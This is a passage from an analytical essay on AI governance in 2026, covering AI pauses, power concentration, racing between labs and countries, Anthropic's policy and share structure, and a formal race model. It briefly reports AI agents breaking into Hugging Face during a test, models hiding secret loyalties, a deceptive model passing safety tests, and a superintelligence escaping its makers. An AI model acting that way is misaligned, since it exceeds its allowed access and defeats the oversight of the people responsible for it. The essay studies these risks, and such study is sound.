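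The two dangers, a coup and the gradual replacement of people by AI, can call for opposite policies. Having several competing AI suppliers makes a coup harder, but competition also pushes every company to replace its workers before its rivals do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A halt would make that assumption false, although companies could keep replacing people with existing models.

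### Power for the winner of a race

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, make the most direct case that racing concentrates power. They argue that a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give them unrivalled economic, military and technological strength. A private company would probably build it with little public oversight, leaving control with perhaps one to ten people, who could make their rule permanent.

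The drafters expect a superintelligence built soon to obey nobody. This argument covers the case in which that main fear is wrong, and is also meant for people who never shared it. The drafters say that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, world leaders would want years to deal with concentrated power, misuse and unemployment.

The policy economist Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, reaches a milder conclusion from similar premises. He lists runaway power concentration among the ways an uncoordinated intelligence explosion could ruin liberal societies, and he wants the ability to impose delays between generations of models. He used a straight-line projection of release dates to forecast about one new frontier model a day by January 2027. In early December 2026 public releases were still weeks or months apart, though he had expected companies to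 keep later models private.

Hammond would let an industry consortium enforce coordinated slowdowns, with narrow exemptions from antitrust law. The consortium would hold considerable power over who may build what. Mowshowitz accepts that some group has to steer and that this is worrying. But if one laboratory is many generations ahead and its models outperform people at everything, he sees no reason to expect a free society to survive merely because nobody is in charge.

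This argument is weak because it depends on the winner having a large lead. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei has said, and a few months' lead in ordinary software does not let anyone overthrow a government. Racing gives the winner decisive power only if progress becomes so fast that a few months' lead matters far more than it does now, or if the leader can stop the others from catching up.

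### Barnett's case against an indefinite halt

Matthew Barnett, who researches the economics of AI, argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a pause could itself concentrate power. He argued that a halt of more than a few decades would probably need a world government, and plausibly a global police state.

He begins with countries' incentives to break a ban on advanced AI. Governments broadly agree that tax havens harm them, but they have never eliminated the havens because each one profits from refusing to cooperate. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more, and could perhaps become richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. To last, a ban would have to outweigh that temptation in every country.

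The ban would also become harder to enforce every year. Barnett takes an estimate of the human brain's computing power to suggest that about 10²⁴ operations might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That many operations cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years, and one estimate, from image recognition, has better algorithms halving the computation required every nine months. If both trends lasted ten years, the same training would cost about

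$1,000,000 ÷ (2⁴ × 2¹³·³) ≈ $6.

If algorithms were frozen and only hardware improved, it would still cost about $62,000. The police would therefore have to stop research as well as watch data centres, and much of that research consists of people sharing ideas, which free countries normally protect. Barnett quotes Bostrom's thought experiment in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that officials monitor around the clock. He adds that the damage could outlast the halt, since East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

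Barnett is unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm, and he acknowledges that his conclusion depends on how well humanity can coordinate. If an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, he would consider a police state the lesser evil. But he doubts that a short pause would stay short. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent exit. A halt that ends only when companies prove their systems safe might never end, because a deceptive model could pass any test now available.

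His figure of 10²⁴ operations is also the training ceiling in the MIRI treaty, which would ban research for the same reason. Its drafters consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable, even if it were possible. They and Barnett disagree over whether a research ban can hold without the surveillance he fears.

### Replies from history

One commenter on Barnett's essay replied that states would abandon a halt rather than accept totalitarian rule. On that view, a ban is more likely to fail by collapsing than by leading to tyranny. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies and that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the last century. His answer shows that such regimes are common, but not that a ban on AI would spread them to countries that are free today.

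Jeffrey Heninger replied at greater length in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. Regulators kept adding requirements until new American nuclear plants were no longer profitable, and between 1978 and 2023 no new plant both started construction and opened. The rest of society carried on, although someone told in 1978 that this would happen might have predicted war, economic collapse or an Orwellian state. Heninger found several technologies that societies have held back for about 50 years through ordinary institutions. He also expects algorithms to improve much more slowly under a ban, since money and talented people would leave the field. That would undermine the nine-month figure that much of Barnett's case depends on.

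Nuclear power was easy to halt, though, because nobody can hide a reactor for long and few companies wanted to build one once the rules had made new plants unprofitable. A banned AI model might be easy to copy and very profitable. Heninger concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely, and he says there is much less evidence about halts lasting 1,000 years. His examples are good evidence that a halt can last a few decades, but little evidence that one can last for centuries.

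Weapons inspection is closer to what a treaty would need, and Al Ramiah and colleagues call the nuclear and chemical regimes the strongest precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries' declarations of nuclear material are correct and complete. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors confirmed in 2023 that every declared stockpile had been destroyed. Neither inspection body has become a world government, partly because they can inspect but not punish. The IAEA reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

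The same division of powers leaves gaps. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and United Nations investigators blamed its government for a sarin attack in 2017. The convention lets members demand surprise "challenge inspections", but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), nobody has ever carried one out. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and the Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons after signing it.

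Inspection regimes also take time to build and meet resistance from industry. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before its members settled on a model inspection agreement, and American drug companies lobbied against biological inspections in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have the same fear. Governments would also resist if inspectors wanted to enter military sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists lack of political will and loss of privacy as large barriers to such access.

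The history of inspections is therefore stronger evidence against Barnett's fear of tyranny than against his doubt that a ban can last. States have run worldwide inspections for half a century without creating a police state, but they have let some violations through. A regime that lets a few through could still slow AI development by years. The MIRI treaty, however, requires that no violator ever succeed, and enforcing that standard would take more power than any weapons inspector has had. The drafters admit that their treaty could enable authoritarian abuse, although they think racing is much more likely to do so. As safeguards, they propose narrow mandates, control by several countries and transparency.

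### Five years at the same level

Suppose a government permits three companies to build frontier AI and holds all of them at the same level of capability for five years. Their models can do most office work and much AI research. The companies may sell and use these models but may not train better ones, and nobody else may train models as good. Other countries have accepted the same limit, because otherwise a foreign developer would overtake all three within about a year.

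| Who could misuse the arrangement | What they could do | What would restrain them | How that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head of government | Refuse a permit to a company that denies a political favour; start a secret project above the ceiling | Permits under general rules, courts, foreign inspectors | Courts are slow, and a leader may appoint loyal inspectors |
| Inspectors | Pass one company's methods to another; ignore a breach in return for a job | Mixed teams from separate agencies, published findings, a waiting period before they join a company | Few people have the skills |
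| One company's leaders | Train a better model in secret; hide a loyalty in models that the army buys | Monitored chips, whistleblowers, audits, purchases from all three companies | A successful cheat has no equal |
| The three companies together | Raise prices; lobby to keep newcomers out | Antitrust law, permits for anyone who meets the conditions | The government may prefer dealing with only three |
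| A foreign government | Secretly build a better model | Treaty inspections, chip controls, intelligence | Inspectors may not get into military sites |

The head of government is the greatest danger in this arrangement, because a leader can order the state to ignore violations that a company would have to hide from it. The halt also does little about AI systems loyal to one leader. If the permitted models can already replace soldiers and officials, a president has five years to install them. A lower ceiling would prevent that but would give up more of the benefits of AI.

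The halt would help most against secret loyalties. The models would stay the same, so auditors would have five years to search them for hidden loyalties, compare the three companies' systems and develop better methods. The halt would also keep any law-abiding company from gaining exclusive access to much better capabilities. But anyone who broke the rules would gain a larger advantage than usual, because everyone else would have stopped developing more capable models.

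How much power a halt gives a leader depends largely on who decides when it ends. If the executive can extend it, each extension renews the leader's power over the companies. If it expires after five years unless the legislature votes to renew it, a leader who wants to keep that power needs the support of many people. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* applies similar reasoning to a different danger, arguing that if the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, it is better for the arrangement to be explicitly temporary.

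### The same five years without a halt

Without the ceiling, the three companies race. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of the nearest rival, and progress doubles in speed every year as models take over more of the research. After five years, the leader is advancing 32 times as fast as at the start. The rival is still only two months behind, but those two months now contain about as much progress as five years did at the original speed.

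These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument about the winner of a race depends on rapid acceleration. Rivals remain a check on the leader if progress is steady, but if it accelerates rapidly, the leader's executives could have access to capabilities that nobody else could match for two months. Even a short monopoly can be very tempting to exploit. Barnett recalls that Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist, argued after 1945 that America should threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear attack to make it accept a world government.

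Some of the checks from the halted version would weaken. Auditors would have to start again with every new model, and a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next before they found it. As models replaced employees, fewer people would know what the company was doing and be able to object. The head of government would have no permits to withhold, but could still form a partnership with the leading company or take it over. Governments can also pressure AI companies without a formal halt, as the Commerce Department did with its order against Anthropic in June 2026.

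A halt moves much of the danger from company executives to the government. If AI research is about to accelerate sharply, continuing the race looks more dangerous than halting, because the power at stake would grow every year instead of staying roughly constant. That judgement assumes the courts and legislature are strong enough to restrain the country's leader. If progress is going to be steady, a halt gives the government dangerous power over permits and prevents little. In a country whose leader already ignores the courts, a halt is the greater danger in either case.

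### One Western project or several

Some people would go further than permitting three companies and merge all Western frontier development into one project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Hadshar and Davidson say this would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they call this a best guess and very uncertain.

They argue that a single project would make a coup easier for three reasons. It would have more resources than any of its predecessors and no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models, leaving everyone else relatively weaker. And it would be closer to the government, because the government's attention is limited and there is only one president. A small group could then keep the best systems to itself, and fewer outsiders would be qualified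 to detect a secret loyalty.

A merger would have advantages too. Western developers would no longer race one another, although teams inside the project might. Competition also sometimes encourages safety as well as haste. One project might be easier to secure against theft, but it would attract more determined thieves. The effect on the race with China is unclear, because pooling all the West's chips could widen the American lead and allow a slowdown later, or it could prompt China to pool its own. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, concedes that several projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

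The designers of a single project could reduce the danger by requiring it to share its models with many companies, which would adapt and sell them, and by limiting its right to lobby or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these limits would hold. A monopoly would not lose business to competitors by withholding access, so it would sell access only as long as someone forced it to. They also ask what would stop the project from ignoring its rules once it became powerful enough.

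This is their strongest point, and it also applies to the three permitted companies. Events since 2024 have weakened some of their other assumptions. They thought it quite feasible to regulate the race between Western companies, but two years later the main American results were a voluntary accord and a few state laws. They also expected competitors to expose one another's failures, but the July 2026 break-in came to light through its victim, Hugging Face. Having several companies also does not guarantee that they are independent of the government. Six technology leaders signed the White House accord with Trump on the same day.

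Their judgement also depends on how likely they think AI itself is to take over. They put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people who want a halt would. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept much more concentration of power if a merger reduced that risk even slightly, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would reduce it.

They reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. Training costs may push some companies out, but if AGI revenue is more than twice the cost of building it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. A leader that was pulling away could be made to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. That would limit its lead without stopping anyone's research, but it would also put powerful models within reach of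 more people who might misuse them.

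## The argument that careful firms should lead

Limiting a leader's advantage makes most sense if any company in front would be about equally dangerous. The seven people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021 thought it mattered a great deal who was in front. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, they felt that OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. The case for building frontier AI themselves has four premises:

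1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever one careful company decides.
2. A careful builder makes a catastrophe less likely than a careless one would.
3. A company at the front can raise its rivals' standards.
4. Its care survives the competition it must win to stay there.

The first premise is true of any single company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would keep developing frontier AI. But OpenAI and Google can say the same, and the premise would be false if all of them stopped together. It gives a company a reason to continue while there is no agreement to slow down, but it doesn't justify opposing such an agreement.

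Roger Dearnaley puts rough numbers on the second premise in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose the careful company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely.

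His sum leaves out what the company's presence does to everyone else. Let p be the probability that the careful company gets there first. Its example raises the rivals' chance of success by b percentage points, and the extra competition lowers everybody's by a points. With the company in the race, the chance that things go well is, in per cent,

60 + 20p + (1 − p)b − a.

If p is one third and b is 3, the company does good only if a, the harm from the haste it adds, is less than about 9 points. Nobody has measured a, and people who admire Anthropic's safety work can still believe that a exceeds 9.

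### The race to the top

Amodei calls the third premise the "race to the top". He means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then letting market-like forces spread it. For example, when Anthropic publishes a safety technique, competitors can copy it, and when it publishes an analysis of its risks, the public learns what to ask of other companies. Amodei insists that he doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI.

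Amodei's best example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a practice it was known for. When they accept, he asks them to mention that practice to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works without any announcement.

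There is some evidence that rivals follow a careful firm's example. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more capable models, in September 2023. OpenAI issued a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind issued one in May 2024. Governments were asking for such documents at the same time, so Anthropic's policy was not the only influence. Anthropic also had embedded evaluators before the White House accord made outside evaluation a shared expectation.

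The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which gives companies letter grades for safety, presents a more mixed picture. Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+ and led in five of the six categories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all received failing grades. Mistral objected, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers add their own safeguards. Even so, some developers have plainly not followed the good example set over the past five years, and a single careless company with a capable enough model could cause a catastrophe.

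The index also found that companies copied one another in loosening their standards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but all four gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Whatever one thinks of military AI, competition can spread a practice whether or not it is careful.

Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has tried for six years to balance the two and has made many mistakes. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic can raise standards from second place, it could have much of the influence without advancing the frontier. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give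 rival companies a false idea of what recruits value.

The third premise is therefore a decent argument for a careful company to stay close to the front, but a much weaker one for it to set the pace of development.

### The commitment that Anthropic dropped

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic voluntarily promised not to train any model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safeguards were good enough. It replaced that promise on 24 February 2026, with the unanimous approval of Amodei and the board. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company no longer felt "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. A week before the change, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported Amodei saying that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

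In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It promises to delay development only if it leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. The old policy required a strong argument that a sufficiently capable model would not make catastrophe much more likely. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that this requirement is now an industry-wide recommendation, which Anthropic will "strive to advance" but does not promise to follow alone.

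The argument in Anthropic's policy is that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would build the most advanced AI, and the world might be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Amodei and Hassabis had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise it, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He thinks people had wrongly come to see the old policy as a way of "binding ourselves to the mast".

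Karnofsky's defence may clear Anthropic of breaking its word, but it weakens the fourth premise. If the promise always depended on what competitors did, the company never meant to stay careful under competition without outside help. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new text as saying that Anthropic will keep pace even when a release would be unsafe, and will hold back only when it is ahead. With its American rivals so close, Anthropic could nearly always argue that it is not clearly ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the appendix on commitments related to competitors.

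### The delayed training run

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which was roughly what it had declined to promise. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary. Dearnaley adds that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

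The decision is better evidence of care than a policy document, because the company made it in a close race and with new shareholders watching. It also went beyond what the company had told investors to expect. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had concluded from the share prospectus that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise pace its development unless the whole industry joined in.

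How much the delay slowed Anthropic is less clear. Lifland's model estimates that it set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued. Another LessWrong commenter asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of initial training and wanted its chips for later stages anyway. A second replies that an employee would expose a sham after such a public statement. METR's staff inside the company could check how it used its chips during those weeks, which would be more reliable than waiting for a whistleblower.

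Anthropic's conduct in 2026 thus supports a modest version of the fourth premise. Its leaders will sometimes accept a delay when they judge it necessary, but they have kept the right to decide otherwise, so outsiders who rely on the company's care are relying on the people who run it.

### Seven founders and a trust

Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record. Its founders had already arranged to give the buyers very little say. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, held jointly by the seven co-founders through a company. Each has pledged to give away most of their wealth, and they can do so without losing that vote. If most of them cannot agree, the special share's votes are split in the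 same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, and the founders in effect choose the other three. The trust's share gives the trustees no financial rights. In October, four of the trust's five seats were filled. The trustees were the head of a health charity, a national-security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

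Shareholders who wanted faster releases could not vote the board out, which protects a careful management. The founders face a weaker check. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that all seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagines the trust's directors wanting to hold back a model for a few months of extra tests, and the founders and employees uniting to remove the trust's power. One dissenting founder could stop that, but the trust would offer the least protection if all the founders agreed on a mistake.

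Financial pressure can also influence Anthropic without shareholder votes. Its 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so a safety decision that lowered the share price would cost many of them a lot of money. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. That is about twelve years of revenue at the rate he gives for the third quarter, $16.8 billion, so Anthropic must grow very fast to pay. He also reads the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants the law to slow. At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and would not bend to business or political pressure. The founders' votes would help him keep that promise, but they would also protect him if he broke it.

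### The MisAnthropic Statement

The day before the shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, attacked the whole argument in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI might escape human control and put power in few hands. It also accuses the company of using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

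Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. They include the leaders of PauseAI, MIRI's president Nate Soares, several Fields Medal-winning mathematicians and the Nobel economist Oliver Hart. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, also signed, as did Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said the signatories disagree on almost everything but all see a danger in any company that has convinced itself its dominance serves everyone.

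Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, picks out three charges from the Center for AI Safety's statement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026): Anthropic promotes recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the first charge. The second is true, but the statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair, because the company published the new policy and Kaplan explained it to a magazine. As for the third, Anthropic helped to soften California's SB 1047 but also supported SB 53, and whether its lobbying amounts to regulatory capture is disputed.

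The statement does not say that another company would be safer, and the Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that none is. Anthropic can be the most careful frontier company and still not be careful enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who spoke to Nolan about the split, said many researchers he knows go further and think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Their fear makes sense if Anthropic is both ahead and not careful enough, because the leader reaches dangerous capabilities first.

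The coalition's breadth makes the statement hard to dismiss as one faction's complaint, but it also limits what the members can recommend together. Soares wants frontier development to stop, Verdon wants it to go faster, and Wolf's company hosts open-weight models that compete with Claude. They agree that Anthropic's self-image gives it no right to lead, but they agree on little about who should lead instead.

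Ten days later, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the company in general terms, telling Nolan that it had sought to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially" and that it remained true to its vision. This restates the race-to-the-top argument but does not explain why the public should accept a promise to delay that applies only when Anthropic is ahead.

### A model of a race to the precipice

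Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined the fourth premise mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level and equals 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

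Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − 0.3. With complete enmity the follower gets nothing from staying behind, so it will overtake whenever s is above 0.3. The leader therefore keeps its safety at 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. In general, the leader can afford a safety level of

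s = lead ÷ e,

up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead or a less hostile follower makes the world safer.

The formulas give the following risks of disaster when enmity is complete and μ = 4, so skill can matter up to four times as much as dropping every precaution.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 8% | 23% |
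| Five teams | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More rivals raise the risk because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. Information raises it because teams that know the race is close cut their precautions to match, which ignorant teams cannot do. However, learning rivals' capabilities as well as one's own can lower the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know everything. Complete ignorance is still the safest case throughout. Skill also matters a great deal. At μ = 1 with complete enmity, even two completely ignorant teams run a 50% risk, because a weak team can win by being reckless.

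The model partly supports letting a careful firm lead, since a team far ahead can take precautions and still win. Anthropic's current policy, under which the company commits to delay only when it leads, follows the same logic. However, the leader's good character is not a factor in the formula. By the same reasoning, if the two teams' enmity differed, the follower's would set the leader's safety level. A conscientious company a few weeks ahead of a ruthless one could take very few precautions without being overtaken. Founding a careful company also adds a team, which raises the risk unless the newcomer pulls well ahead.

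These results depend on the assumptions that the first team to finish takes everything, each team chooses its safety level once, and no government intervenes. They also depend on the assumption that safety always reduces speed and brings no benefit except a better chance of survival. With his race to the top, Amodei in effect rejects this last assumption. If careful companies attract better researchers and more customers, safety slows them less. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, a leader with the same 0.3 advantage could choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3.

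The model is too optimistic because it assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had won the race, and a trailing company could have a similar accident with a more capable model. A legal minimum for safety would help with both problems, because every team would have to meet it however close the race was.

### Whether China would take the lead

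A second version of the argument is about countries. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build very powerful AI first, and many opponents of any slowdown consider that reason enough. The claim needs separate evidence, because an American company could be the best one to lead at home and still face no threat from a Chinese company for years.

Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months, and open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trail closed ones by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. These figures roughly agree, and they allow months of extra safety work but not years. Dearnaley suspects that Chinese developers have begun to fall behind because American companies made it harder to train new models on the answers of American ones, though this is a guess.

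A short lead does not show that China is racing for superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder has made general AI his goal, but the Chinese government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 stresses spreading AI through industry and public services. The Manhattan Project is a warning against assuming that a rival is racing. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but Germany had given up on building one during the war. Allied investigators found this out in late 1944, but the project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving.

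### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing China to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They start from the racers' own assumption that the first country to build one would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, three dangers follow:

1. A rival that saw such an advantage coming would have strong reasons to sabotage the project or attack before it was finished.
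2. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower would be powerful enough to escape its makers, and a race would leave them less time to learn to control it.
3. Whoever controlled the system could overpower domestic opponents as well as foreign ones, so a democracy might win the race and lose its democracy.

If a superintelligence would not be decisive, these dangers shrink, but so does the reason to race.

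Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears that the other will. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 100, racing alone at 70, a race by both at 40 and being the only one to hold back at 20. It should hold back if the probability q that the other side does so satisfies

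100q + 20(1 − q) > 70q + 40(1 − q),

which means a probability above 40%. Inspections that raise confidence past that point would let both countries stop racing, even if neither liked the other.

The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on preferring that both sides hold back over racing alone. A president who felt sure of controlling a superintelligence would have the opposite preference and would race even against a rival known to be holding back. The argument is most persuasive to people who already take loss of control seriously. Amodei is one of them, but he only partly escapes the trap. He wants to slow down and negotiate with China, but he also wants to keep the American lead while doing so, and Chinese leaders could reasonably interpret that as racing.

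### Chips and a hotline

Export controls could lengthen America's lead over China without any American company going faster. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the chip embargo troubled his company more than any lack of money, which suggests that the controls do hamper Chinese developers. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue, which suggests that the American government does not think it is in a decisive race.

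In his second essay, Amodei answers the China objection partly by supporting three bills on chips and chipmaking machines, which Mowshowitz lists. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking machines, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales to China, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to report their location. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

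In the race model, such controls raise the leader's safety level by widening its lead but lower it by increasing the follower's enmity. If they widen the lead from 0.3 to 0.5, but the resentment they cause raises enmity from 0.6 to 1, the leader's safety level stays at 0.5. Controls therefore improve safety most when the leader uses the extra time for precautions and gives the follower some reason to believe that it is doing so.

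The two governments took a small step of that kind in September 2026, during a Chinese state visit to the United States. According to Amodei's essay, the White House moved to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline does not limit training runs or verify anything. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Both governments found the two agreements worthwhile, though the hotline did not cause the treaty.

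An AI hotline would be useful if an American company's agents accidentally broke into Chinese computers, since Beijing might otherwise mistake the intrusion for an attack. But a prompt warning would depend on the company quickly noticing what its agents had done, and OpenAI was slow to notice in July.

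## Other leaders: public, international, open and citizen-directed AI

Some critics think the problem is letting any company lead. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei's September proposals were sincere but did not want "a few humans in control of intelligence". *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects that nobody elected Sam Altman to decide how much harm the world should accept in return for AI's benefits.

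People who agree on this have very different replacements in mind.

| Who would lead | Who decides | Who pays | Who can remove the decision-makers | What happens to speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public laboratory beside the companies | Its scientists and the agency that funds them | Taxpayers | Ministers, and voters through them | Little change at the frontier |
| A nationalised company | The head of government | Taxpayers and customers | Voters, at the next election | Whatever the government wants |
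| One international project (MAGIC) | Member states and their experts | Member states | Its designers do not say | Everyone else stops, and the project moves slowly |
| Separate chip, cloud and model companies | More companies than now | Investors and customers | Shareholders | Uncertain |
| Publishers of open-weight models | The publisher until release, then anyone | The publisher | Nobody, after release | AI spreads faster |
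| A citizens' assembly | People drawn by lot | Governments or donors | Nobody, but their terms end | Whatever they choose, if companies obey |

### The 2023 reply to the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots". Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the paper, rejected the letter's framing. Google had pushed Gebru out in 2020 in a dispute over the paper, and she had since founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. The four wrote that fear of imaginary "powerful digital minds" distracted people from the harm companies were already doing by taking data without permission, exploiting workers and flooding the internet with synthetic media that reproduced prejudice. They also counted the concentration of power among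 these harms.

They wanted the law to hold the leading AI developers accountable more than they wanted to replace them. Companies would have to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when people were looking at synthetic media, and take responsibility for their products' output. Legislators would set the rules, companies would bear the cost of complying, and development would slow only by the time compliance took.

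These demands don't depend on any forecast, so someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can support them. But the contrast between real and imaginary harms is less convincing now, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 caused a real harm of the kind the letter's supporters feared. Publishing OpenAI's training data would not have stopped them. Making OpenAI responsible for its systems' outputs would have been more useful, because it would owe its victim compensation whether or not anyone called the software a mind.

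### Public laboratories and nationalisation

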